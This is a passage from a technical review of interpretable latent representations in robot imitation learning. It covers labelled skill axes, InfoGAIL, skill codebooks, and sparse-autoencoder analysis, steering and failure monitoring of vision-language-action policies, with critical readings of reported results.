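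Hristov and Ramamoorthy used continuous dimensions because the discrete labels describe the motion only roughly. Two presses can both be labelled soft even though one is softer than the other, and a continuous dimension can represent that difference.

To generate a soft press, they fitted a Gaussian to the latents that went with "soft", drew a sample from it and decoded the sample together with a picture of the table. They did this 1,000 times for each label on each of five new pictures, and checked by fixed rules whether the motion matched the label. These are the results for the VAE:

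| Requested label | Accuracy without labels in training | Accuracy with labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 95% |
| Right | 82% | 87% |
| Front | 86% | 93% |
| Behind | 97% | 99% |
| Soft | 4% | 92% |
| Hard | 95% | 100% |
| Short | 96% | 100% |
| Long | 59% | 90% |
| Slow | 93% | 95% |
| Fast | 52% | 68% |

The VAE without labels pressed hard almost regardless of the request. It scored 95% on "hard" and 4% on "soft", averaging about 50%, which is chance level. Labels fixed this, but they weren't the only possible fix. An adversarial autoencoder, a related model that here used a uniform prior, did about as well on the manner labels when trained without labels as when trained with them. Hristov and Ramamoorthy suspect that a uniform prior helps because it has no peak for the latents to collapse into.

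This test also doesn't show that force has its own axis, since each sample took all eight numbers from the Gaussian for the requested label. A stricter test combined requests, such as hard, long and fast, and set only the dimension reserved for each. Only the models trained with labels could combine requests reliably, and those with a fully continuous latent did better than one that used discrete variables for the labels. This is good evidence that the named axes controlled the generated motions separately.

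The researchers evaluated generated recordings and left execution on the robot for later, so we don't know whether the robot would have pressed correctly. They also wrote the rules themselves after inspecting the data. One published rule counts a press as short if it stays near maximum effort for more than 50 time steps and as long otherwise, which looks reversed.

In a second task, the robot poured into a red cup or a blue cup. Moving the reserved dimension from −2 to 2 gradually shifted the pouring motion from one cup to the other. Every intermediate value makes sense for force, but at a value halfway between the two cups, the robot might well pour the contents onto the table.

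### Adjusting a motion while it happens

The dabbing model generates all 240 time steps of a motion at once, so a user can't ask for less pressure halfway through. *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics* addresses this by training on overlapping 50-step windows of the demonstrations. Pressure is labeled 0 for weak, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for strong, and speed is labeled on a similar scale. One latent dimension encodes pressure, another encodes speed, and a spare one stays at zero while the robot works.

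At each step, the policy predicts the next 50 steps, and the robot follows a weighted average of the overlapping predictions. This makes the motion less abrupt when the user changes a command. Without the averaging, the arm shook so badly that all ten trials failed.

The researchers tested the method on a real arm that wiped a whiteboard. They varied one latent dimension at a time, fitted a line to the resulting pressure or speed, and compared it with a line fitted to labelled reference motions. A perfect match scores 0. Under the published formula, a dimension that had no effect and left the robot at a middling speed and pressure would score slightly above 1.

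With a recurrent network, the speed dimension had a good score for speed, 0.22. The pressure dimension scored 0.63 for pressure, but so did the speed dimension. A score this low is possible only if pressure rises with the command, so a user who asked for faster wiping would also have got harder wiping. With a transformer, another type of network, the pressure dimension mainly changed the speed, and the speed dimension had no useful effect on speed. A label that is correct during training can therefore still be misleading when the robot moves.

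The method failed when the task was to put down a block and the labels were left, centre and right. The robot completed every trial, but the labelled dimensions scored between 0.97 and 2.06 for position. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between discrete labels and continuous dimensions, and suggests adding gating like that in the gated VAE. But left and right worked well as labels on continuous dimensions in the dabbing experiment.

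The windows, which each cover about two seconds, may be a better explanation. While the arm is reaching for the block, its motion contains little information about where the block will go. Once the arm is carrying the block to the left, its current position already shows the direction, and the decoder receives that position separately. The latent dimension may therefore have had little to add at any point in the task.

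### Codes that must show in behaviour

Labels work only for properties that someone thought of in advance. When several people demonstrate a task, they may differ in ways that nobody has named. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) introduced a method for finding such differences without labels.

They began with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator network tries to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's while the policy learns to fool it. If some experts overtake on the left and others on the right, GAIL has no reason to keep the two styles apart. InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a code c, which the program draws at random before each episode and then keeps fixed. The policy could simply ignore the code, so training also rewards it for behaving in a way that lets another network, Q, work out which code it received. The reward is

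L_I = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c)

where τ is the trajectory and H(c) is the entropy of the code. In practice Q looks at single pairs of state and action, because processing whole trajectories of images would cost too much. L_I is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

Take two equally likely codes, so that H(c) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the policy ignores the code, Q can do no better than 50%, and L_I = ln 0.5 + 0.69 = 0. If the two codes lead to different driving and Q gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, L_I = ln 0.9 + 0.69 ≈ 0.59. The complete objective is

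min over π and Q, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁L_I − λ₂H(π)

where D is the discriminator and H(π) encourages some randomness in the policy's actions. The discriminator keeps the policy close to human driving, so the easiest way to make the code visible is to tie it to a difference that already exists between the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 80 demonstrations of overtaking, some on the left and some on the right. One value of the code came to correspond to overtaking on the left and the other to overtaking on the right. Q assigned moments from the human demonstrations to the correct style 81.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method, and 90.8% for a convolutional network trained as a classifier. Plain GAIL produced a car that overtook on the right and then swerved suddenly to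 the left.

The method reduces the need for labels but has other drawbacks. The researchers had to decide in advance how many values the code could take and how often each should occur. The policy had to practise in a simulator, with an extra reward for staying on the road. After training, someone had to watch the car to find out what each value meant, and the numbering of the values is arbitrary.

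The demonstrations also differed in one conspicuous way. If the drivers had differed in speed and caution too, a code with two values might have captured either of these or some blend. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't settle such a choice when the factors are independent. A code that must be recoverable from behaviour can still mix several differences.

### Codebooks of short skills

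A single code per episode suits overtaking, but a kitchen robot might open the microwave, move the kettle and switch on a light in one episode. Several systems therefore divide each demonstration into segments and assign each segment an entry from a skill codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The encoder outputs a vector, and the program replaces it with the nearest entry. If the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2), the policy receives (1, 0). Because the list is short, a person can watch all the segments that share an entry and try to name the skill.

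Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, use a codebook to separate skills shared by several tasks from skills specific to one. They trained on 71 demonstrations of three four-step tasks in a simulated kitchen. All three tasks included opening the microwave, for example, but only one included moving the kettle. Each demonstration had a label for its task but none marking where one step ended and the next began.

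During training, the program may match each moment of a demonstration only with codebook entries for the labelled task. Moving the kettle always occurs under the same task label, so training pulls its encoding close to one entry. Opening the microwave occurs under all three labels. The encodings of that step therefore get pulled towards three different entries and end up somewhere between them. The program converts the distances into probabilities and computes their entropy:

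p(k) = exp(−‖z − eₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − eⱼ‖²)  and  H = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

With squared distances of 0.1, 4 and 4 to the three entries, the probabilities are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the entropy is about 0.19. With three equal distances, the entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Entropy is therefore low for a skill specific to one task and high for a shared skill, and a sudden change in entropy marks a boundary. A later stage looks for finer boundaries and groups similar segments into skills.

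This is an elegant way to get structure from very few labels, but the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the data. Moving a kettle counts as specific to one task only because just one of the three tasks involves the kettle, and adding another task with a kettle would make it a shared skill. The procedure also forces all demonstrations of a task into the same sequence of skills, so some of the consistency Zhu and colleagues report comes from the method itself. To support their claim that the skills match human intuition, they offer a cluster plot, which is weak evidence about what a latent contains.

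According to the abstract, the method has high success rates, but the results table gives only the error in predicting the next step. The average error was 6.9 for the better version of the method and 10.6 for the best competing method that also used skills. An ordinary policy without skills, given only the task label, had an error of 2.1. Dividing the behaviour into skills therefore seems to have made imitation less accurate, at least on familiar tasks.

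Codebooks can also collapse, so that only a few entries are used. In *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training the choice of skills too closely together with the control of movement. They cite LISA, an earlier system that learns a codebook from demonstrations paired with written instructions. In their own system, DASL, a slow network reads the instruction and picks a skill at fixed intervals, while a fast network chooses an action at every step. During training, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, encourages different behaviours to use different entries. A single loss still trains all the components, so skill choice and movement control are separated mainly by how often each network runs.

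On a benchmark where a simulated arm follows reworded instructions, DASL succeeded 50% of the time from images, compared with 30% for LISA. When the policies received the exact state of the world instead, DASL succeeded 54% of the time and LISA 11%. A transformer with no skill codebook achieved 18% from images and 34% from exact states, so LISA's codebook may have helped with images but hurt with exact states. DASL also scored higher than LISA on kitchen tasks, although another method, LADS, outperformed both when it had exact states.

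These figures show that a skill codebook need not ruin performance, but they aren't evidence that people can interpret its entries, because a robot can succeed with codes that nobody can name. DASL also differs from LISA in several ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which change produced the improvement.

Even when every skill has a name, the network that chooses between them may be opaque. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree to choose the skill instead, so a person can follow the tree's tests on the current state down to the skill it selects. A neural network still turns that skill into movements, so the tree can explain why the robot reached for the kettle but not how it moved its arm.

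### What counts as a skill

These systems use the word "skill", or something close to it, for quite different things. They also divide the work between people and algorithms differently:

| System | What people supply | What remains unnamed after training | What the skill, or its nearest equivalent, is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL-IL | Groups of episodes that share a map or a list of tasks | The individual dimensions inside each part | What the same tasks have in common in different environments |
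| Hristov and Ramamoorthy | One descriptive label per demonstration | The spare dimensions and the encoding of the picture | The manner and place of a single kind of action |
| Li and colleagues | The number of styles and a simulator | Every value of the code | A style that lasts for a whole episode |
| Zhu and colleagues | One task label per demonstration | Each group of segments | A short segment of behaviour |
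| Chen and colleagues | One written instruction per demonstration | Each codebook entry | A choice that guides the next few actions |

SKILL-IL would probably count a soft press and a hard press as the same skill, because its task list specifies only pressing, not how hard to press. Conversely, the dabbing model has no code that distinguishes pressing from pouring, because each version of it learned only one task. Users need SKILL-IL's kind of skill or a codebook to know what the robot is doing, and a labelled axis to make it gentler.

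The systems also differ on what makes a skill reusable. For Zhu and colleagues, a skill must recur in several tasks, while in SKILL-IL it must carry over to a new environment. By SKILL-IL's definition, moving a kettle is a skill even if only one task needs it. The three tasks in the codebook experiment share one kitchen, so the code for opening the microwave could include where that microwave stands. Only demonstrations from kitchens with different layouts could separate the motion from the microwave's location.

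None of the rival methods reserves a part of the latent for knowledge of the environment. The dabbing model compresses its picture of the table into four unlabelled numbers and passes them to the decoder along with the latent. Its left-right axis combines skill with knowledge, since the same arm movement counts as left or right depending on where the cube is. An operator could read from the named axes that the robot will press softly to the left of the cube, but couldn't read the network's estimate of the cube's position. If that estimate is wrong, the robot will press in the wrong place even though the labels look right.

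A designer could combine the approaches, using pairs of episodes to separate skill from task knowledge and then user labels to give the skill part readable axes. The labels would supply the information that block disentanglement lacks, but someone would have to group the episodes as well as label them.

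## The case for interpreting a policy after training

SKILL-IL, labelled axes and skill codebooks all require a designer to shape the latent space while the policy is learning. The alternative is to train the policy for performance alone, then work out what its latents encode.

Interpreting a policy after training suits the policies people most want to understand. The most capable robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. Their developers train them without reserving parts for skill and knowledge. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The two best, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, succeeded about 95% of the time. Adding reserved parts to such a model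 would mean retraining it on suitably paired episodes, and the new model might perform worse.

Designers also have to choose a division before they know what the policy will learn. If they reserve separate parts for skill and task knowledge, they may be dividing a computation that would otherwise have split differently or not at all. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, warn that a policy can succeed at its tasks without forming clean concepts that transfer between them. Forcing such a policy into two parts could produce labels that don't match what the parts do. But someone who interprets it after training won't find clean concepts either.

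### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can recover the task from a VLA's latents, but it detects only what the investigator chose to look for. Much recent work therefore uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a latent into many candidate features without labels. An SAE is a separate network trained on a finished policy's activations, so it leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

An activation is the vector that a layer of the policy computes for one token, which is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a piece of the coming action. In the part of the VLA π0.5 that generates movements, each activation has 1,024 numbers. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. An SAE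 tries to undo the mixing by giving each quantity its own direction. In the version that Grant and colleagues use, the encoder and decoder are

z = TopK(W(h − b))  and  ĥ = Wᵀz + b

where h is the activation, b is a learned offset, and each row of W is the direction of one feature. The encoder measures how far h extends in each direction, and TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. This gives the sparse code z. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its value in the code and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Grant and colleagues used four or eight times as many features as the activation has numbers and kept 64 active at a time.

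Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and k be 1. For h = (1.3, 1.6), the encoder's three results are 1.3, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. Only the last survives, so z = (0, 0, 2.06), and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (1.24, 1.65). The squared error is about 0.006. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32)‖r − r̂‖²

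Here r = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, and r̂ is an estimate of r built from features that have stopped firing. The second term brings these dead features back into use. Instead of keeping only the largest activations, Ahmed and colleagues set negative values to zero and penalize the total activation of the features, which has a similar effect.

Like any method that learns without labels, an SAE needs a built-in assumption. It assumes that only a few quantities matter at any moment.

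To test whether the policy uses a feature, researchers change its value and watch the robot. Jin and colleagues multiply the chosen features by α and add only the resulting difference to the activation:

h′ = h + (α − 1) Σ zᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Setting α to 0 removes a feature, and setting it above 1 amplifies it. In the example, halving the third feature changes h from (1.3, 1.6) to about (0.68, 0.78). The edit keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild.

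A single direction represents some quantities poorly, such as a gripper's position in space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore gives each feature a block of numbers, three in the main comparisons, which switch on and off together. If a quantity traces a curve through activation space, an ordinary SAE needs a different feature for each section of the curve, while one block can represent the whole curve. But the axes inside a block are arbitrary, so a block is interpretable only as a whole, like the parts in SKILL-IL.

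### How a feature gets its name

Researchers can name a feature in a language model by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Jin and colleagues point out that this is harder for a VLA because it outputs movements, and a movement may have no clear meaning until many later steps have succeeded.

Grant and colleagues start from a list of concepts and look for matching features. They score each feature by

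score = d × frequency

where d is the difference between its average activation in tasks with and without the concept, measured in standard deviations, and frequency is the share of samples in which it is among the 64 active features. A feature with a difference of 2 that is active in half the samples scores 1. They found features for 79 concepts in this way, but they concede that some apparently encode general movements with no clear meaning.

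Jin and colleagues start from the robot's path. A program picks out the points needed to redraw it to within a set error. These points tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. The program then groups similar moments into events and scores every feature by whether its activation jumps, rises or falls at those events. A vision-language model can describe each event in words, but these descriptions don't establish what a feature means, which Jin and colleagues list as an open problem.

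Ahmed and colleagues use the strictest naming rule. They fix the list of concepts in advance, then compute precision and recall for each pair of feature and concept. Precision is the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature fires. For example, if the gripper is about to close at 1,000 moments, and a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them at those moments, its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.19. They name a feature only if both numbers clear a minimum, and keep the name only if both clear it again on episodes that weren't used to choose the name.

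In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), Rogers, Lin and Brown have a vision-language model write the descriptions, then test how well each description predicts when its feature becomes active in new clips. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 12 pairings of a feature with a task, AUROC averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. Some descriptions were very accurate, but one did worse than guessing, at 0.42.

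### Whether movement comes apart from task and place

A skill, as SKILL-IL uses the term, should still work when the objects move. To test whether π0.5 represents movements in this way, Grant and colleagues recorded its activations during one task and wrote them into the policy while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. They replaced the activations for the upcoming actions in the last two layers of the action expert, the network within π0.5 that generates movements. If those activations encoded something like "pick up the bowl", the robot should have reached for the bowl wherever it was in the new scene.

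The simulated robot followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed the new task in only 2.6%. Random vectors of the same size produced the old movement no more often than chance. On a real UR10e arm, the recorded activations made the arm perform the old task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the original object 10–15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, where it closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there.

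The result varied between VLAs. The old movement prevailed in 52% of SmolVLA's episodes and in either 57% or 7% of GR00T N1.5's, depending on the measure.

These activations combine how to move with where to go. But without the injected activations, the same policy on the real arm reached for the displaced object. The last two layers come just before the output, where almost any policy's activations would probably specify a particular path, so the experiment can't show that earlier layers also mix movement and place. Tests that move the objects without injecting activations are more worrying. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which such changes cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%.

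The choice of goal was easier to separate. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler in scenes with several possible goals. They then added a single direction, computed from runs with the real instruction, to an early layer of the vision-language model inside π0.5. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared to 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. Similar edits worked on three of the other four VLAs, though some needed a different edit at each word position. The researchers didn't test whether such an edit could override a competing instruction.

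π0.5 therefore seems to divide its work into choosing a goal and producing a movement to particular coordinates. This supports the worry about choosing the wrong division, because a skill part and a knowledge part would have cut straight through the second half. But it also gives the other side an argument. Demonstrations that always show an object in roughly the same place give a policy little reason to separate the movement from the place, and SKILL-IL's paired episodes would supply one. A tenfold cut in the number of demonstrations made no difference to the injection result, but Grant and colleagues expect that more varied demonstrations would weaken it.

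The experiments on block features show a finer separation in another VLA, MolmoAct2. The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, asked for one, and edited features to redirect the predicted reach towards the other. They edited the encoding of the object's name in layer 3, the encoding of the image in layer 7, and the target's location in layer 23. On held-out comparisons, the edited blocks reproduced 84%, 85% and nearly 100% of the effect of replacing the full activations at those points. The target's name and location can therefore be edited separately, at least for the first stretch of movement. The test leaves open whether the policy also stores a way of grasping that is independent of location.

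Ahmed and colleagues come closest to dividing knowledge from skill, although they don't use those terms. Some of their named features describe the current state, such as "gripper near the bowl", and others describe the next decision, such as "gripper closing next". This distinction comes from the researchers' list of concepts, so it shows that the policy has features matching both kinds of name, but not that the policy itself separates them. The descriptions from Rogers and colleagues mix different kinds of information. One roughly describes the arm moving right from the stove towards the handle of a moka pot without holding it, which combines a movement, an object and a place.

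### General features and memorised ones

According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026) classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. The rest were memorised, meaning that they fired in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. These results are discouraging because memorised features are little help in predicting how a policy will behave in other scenes.

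The label "memorised" depends on the data as well as on the policy. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), people inspect a sample of features, and a classifier sorts the rest using statistics such as how many episodes a feature covers. If a kettle appears in only one scene, even a feature that reliably detects kettles will cover few episodes, so the classifier could label it memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the discouraging figures to the method used by Swann and colleagues, who averaged all the tokens in a frame into one vector before fitting the SAE and had a person name each feature from the episodes in which it fired. Ahmed and colleagues used a separate vector for each token and their own naming rule, and found many features whose names still applied for unseen starting positions and for an unseen task. They found no such names for individual neurons or random directions in the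 same policy.

The two findings are compatible because a rule that keeps only features with reliable names can yield many good features even when most of the dictionary is memorised. Unseen starting positions are also a fairly mild test compared with a new environment.

Other results suggest that some features are shared between tasks but may not generalize much further. Jin and colleagues removed features they had selected for events in one task and found that success fell almost as much on other tasks in the same suite. They infer that many of the features are involved in movements common to several tasks. For MolmoAct2, features chosen on one set of episodes kept most of their effect on held-out episodes. Rogers and colleagues found a feature that was strongly active in failures on four tasks.

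But an SAE itself may not carry over between environments. Grant and colleagues trained one on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO and applied it to the same architecture on a different simulated robot. At the first layer, it explained 99% of the variance in LIBERO but only 34% on the new robot. By the middle layers, it explained none of the variance on the new robot. Interpreting a policy on a new robot may therefore require training a new SAE and naming its features again.

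### Whether changing a feature changes what the robot does

Jin and colleagues removed one feature at a time from OpenVLA and π0.5, choosing features either by their event score or at random. These are average success rates on LIBERO for four of the layers:

| Layer | No edit | One event-related feature removed | One random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
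| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, last layer | 96.4% | 15.2% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event score identified features that mattered, whereas removing features chosen for their high average activation caused a drop of only about 4 points. In the action expert, however, removing highly active features did as much damage as removing event-related ones, which Jin and colleagues interpret as broad sensitivity. If removing a feature stops the robot from doing anything, the policy depends on that feature, but this is weak evidence of what the feature means. In the vision-language model, removing any single feature had little effect, perhaps because several carry the same information.

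Grant and colleagues found a similar spread. Removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the VLA. A null result is therefore poor evidence that the policy does not use a concept.

Gentler edits are more informative. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in π0.5's action expert by a factor of 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 trials. Another feature added 7.2 cm on a different task, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. The first feature came from the random sample, so a useful control can sometimes be found without the event score. In a task where a real robot approached coloured chips, suppressing features in the action expert's last layer left the arm further from the requested colour. The researchers kept these edits small because strong ones can cause large, dangerous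 movements.

Ahmed and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a feature can have the effect its name suggests. They held individual features of OpenVLA at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features held at the same strength did not steer the arm. These features control simple movements, so the result doesn't show that an edit could produce a new skill. Jin and colleagues found it harder to induce a new behaviour with one feature, because the robot has to coordinate many actions as the scene changes.

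On MolmoAct2, the block features didn't clearly steer better than an ordinary SAE trained on the same 52 million activations:

| Point of the edit | Blocks needed | Effect reproduced with blocks | SAE features needed | Effect reproduced with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Target's location | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

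The first two edits needed fewer blocks than SAE features, but each block has three values. The image edit therefore changed about 61 values with blocks and 36 with the SAE, and the SAE still reproduced more of the effect. But with roughly the same number of active values, removing the most active blocks moved the predicted gripper position further than removing SAE features, and single blocks predicted the robot's state better.

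The same researchers also changed the policy's behaviour through its training data. They found a block feature associated with recovery from failed attempts and traced it to the demonstrations that had shaped it. Masking fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens removed the recovery behaviour.

### Predicting and explaining failures

One practical way to test these features is to see whether they can warn an operator in time. Rogers and colleagues ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from SAE features. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations, so the features kept the useful information but added little.

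To test whether the warning also came early enough, they restored saved moments from the simulation and let the policy try again from each one. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the policy's estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Before that point, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, with heavily overlapping margins of error. At a sensitive setting, the alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful runs. At a strict setting, it caught 33% of failures in time and went off in 14% of successful runs.

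Part of this success may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA completed 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that only detected moka pots would predict failure quite well. The features also come from image tokens at the first layer, where the network has done little processing. A feature that fires as the gripper hovers beside a pot may therefore encode what the camera sees rather than the policy's decision. Rogers and colleagues report associations without editing the features, and present the features as possible clues to the causes of failure.

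Ahmed and colleagues try to explain the alarm as well as raise it. Their monitor tracks how long and how steadily each named feature has been on, and a linear formula turns these measurements z into an alarm score:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here z̄ⱼ is the reference value of measurement j, wⱼ is its weight, and s̄ is the score at the reference values. If a measurement for "bowl grasped" has a weight of −2 and is 0.5 below its reference value, it adds 1 to the score. The system reports the named features that contributed most.

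Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy had the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too soon. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is off, the system reports that the policy closed the gripper too soon. Separating skill from task knowledge in the latent space should make this kind of explanation possible, but here the system gets it from an ordinary VLA.

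The named features detected π0.5's failures with an AUROC of 0.991 and half as many false alarms as the full activations, which had an AUROC of 0.988. These figures aren't comparable with those from Rogers and colleagues, who used a different policy and predicted the final outcome throughout each episode, whereas Ahmed and colleagues trained their alarm on failed episodes only from the moment the failure began.

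The sum shows exactly why the monitor raised the alarm, but the monitor is a separate model from the policy, and a feature can contribute to its score without having caused the robot's mistake. The monitor uses only named features, so if an unnamed feature caused the mistake, the explanation will leave it out.

### What the reconstruction misses

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and small errors can ruin a robot's actions. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations in layer 16 with a reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance, its success rate fell from 68% to zero. The last layer gave the best result of those they tried, but the success rate still fell to 34.8%. OpenVLA chooses each action as a series of seven tokens, each from 256 possible values, so a slight error can make it choose the wrong value, and the mistakes then accumulate.

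Policies that output continuous movements tolerate reconstruction better, but the result depends on how the SAE handles tokens. Grant and colleagues compared SAEs that rebuild each token separately with SAEs that rebuild only the average over tokens:

| VLA | Normal success | Each token rebuilt separately | Average rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
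| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging erases the difference between approaching an object and handling it, which π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT apparently rely on. Grant and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the method separately for each VLA. The damage isn't inevitable, since Jin and colleagues used different SAEs and kept π0.5's success at around 96%, close to its normal level.

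One way to deal with reconstruction error is to add only the change produced by an edit back to the original activation, as Jin and colleagues do. This protects the robot's behaviour, but the part of the activation that the SAE missed still influences the actions and remains uninterpreted. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, that part was only 0.1% of the variance, but the policy couldn't work without it.

The other reply is to change what the SAE learns to preserve. The study of block features trains the SAE with each reconstruction error weighted by how much it changes the probability of the correct action, so an error that doesn't affect the action adds nothing to the training loss. This SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately but preserved the predicted actions better.

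The features may also be unstable. Jin and colleagues report that reconstruction quality and the robot's success stayed stable when they retrained their SAEs from different random seeds. But two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well from different features, so feature 846, which raised the bowl, might not reappear in the next run. Ahmed and colleagues test their feature names on new episodes, which guards against names that fit by chance, but the names apply to only one SAE, and anyone who retrains it would have to repeat the naming and the tests.

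## Do the parts contain what their labels say?

The designer labels the reserved parts "skill" and "knowledge" before training, so the labels describe what each part was intended to contain. Someone still has to check what training put there. Researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder after training, from evidence about what activates them.

### How to look inside a part

To test whether the skill part encodes the task, a researcher trains a probe to predict the task from the skill part of many saved latents. The probe's accuracy on new latents is informative only when compared with guessing, which would be right 16.7% of the time for six equally common tasks.

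A high score shows that the part contains the information, but a low score may only mean that the classifier was too simple. Suppose the skill part has two numbers, where (1, 1) and (−1, −1) stand for breaking a rock, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) stand for baking bread. A linear probe separates the tasks with a straight line, and no line can classify more than three of these four points correctly. A small neural network can learn to multiply the two numbers, and the sign of the product gives the task every time.

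For this reason *LeWorldModel* (2026), which trains networks to predict how a scene will change, uses both kinds of probe. Linear probes test whether information is easy to reach, and non-linear probes test whether it is present at all, possibly in an entangled form. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that linear probes can also miss information when the latent has fewer dimensions than the true state, because the latent may contain the whole state in a form that no linear probe can decode.

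A good probe score also doesn't mean that the latent is useful to the robot. In a test environment called TwoRoom, the model from *LeWorldModel* matched or beat a rival on every probe but was worse at planning.

A part decoder produces a picture instead of a score, so a viewer may notice information that nobody thought to probe for. But the decoder also learns what maps usually look like. If the house is in the top left corner of every training map, the decoder will draw it there whatever latent it receives. The picture can also hide information that has no particular location. If the skill part encoded that the map contains a house, but not where, the decoder would probably produce a blur.

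In a latent traversal, the researcher changes one number or one part, holds the rest fixed and watches the decoder's output. This is roughly a test of what Shu and colleagues call restrictiveness, since changing the skill part should not change the map. Vowels and colleagues did this with faces, but for a skill latent the output can be a movement. Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, moved step by step from one latent code to another and saw a simulated four-legged robot gradually change its direction or speed. They conclude that the latent captures the underlying range of useful motions. They may be right, but a smooth transition is weak evidence that any single number has a meaning, because neural networks usually respond gradually to small changes in their input. A traversal also tests only how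 the decoder responds, so the encoder could store the map in a number that the decoder has learned to ignore, and the traversal would not show it.

Cluster plots show many latents at once. The usual method, t-SNE, assigns each pair of latents a probability pᵢⱼ of being neighbours, which is high if they are close together. It scatters one point per latent on a flat page, computes similar probabilities qᵢⱼ from the distances on the page, and moves the points to minimise

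Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Placing two close neighbours far apart in the plot adds a large penalty, because p is large and q becomes small. For two latents that are far apart, p is almost zero and the term nearly vanishes, so the plot is a poor guide to the distances between clusters. The method also adjusts its scale to how crowded each region is, which makes the spread of the points unreliable. Anakewat and colleagues cautiously suggest that their skills are more diverse than those of an earlier method because their points cover more of the plot, but the robot's movements would be better evidence of diversity.

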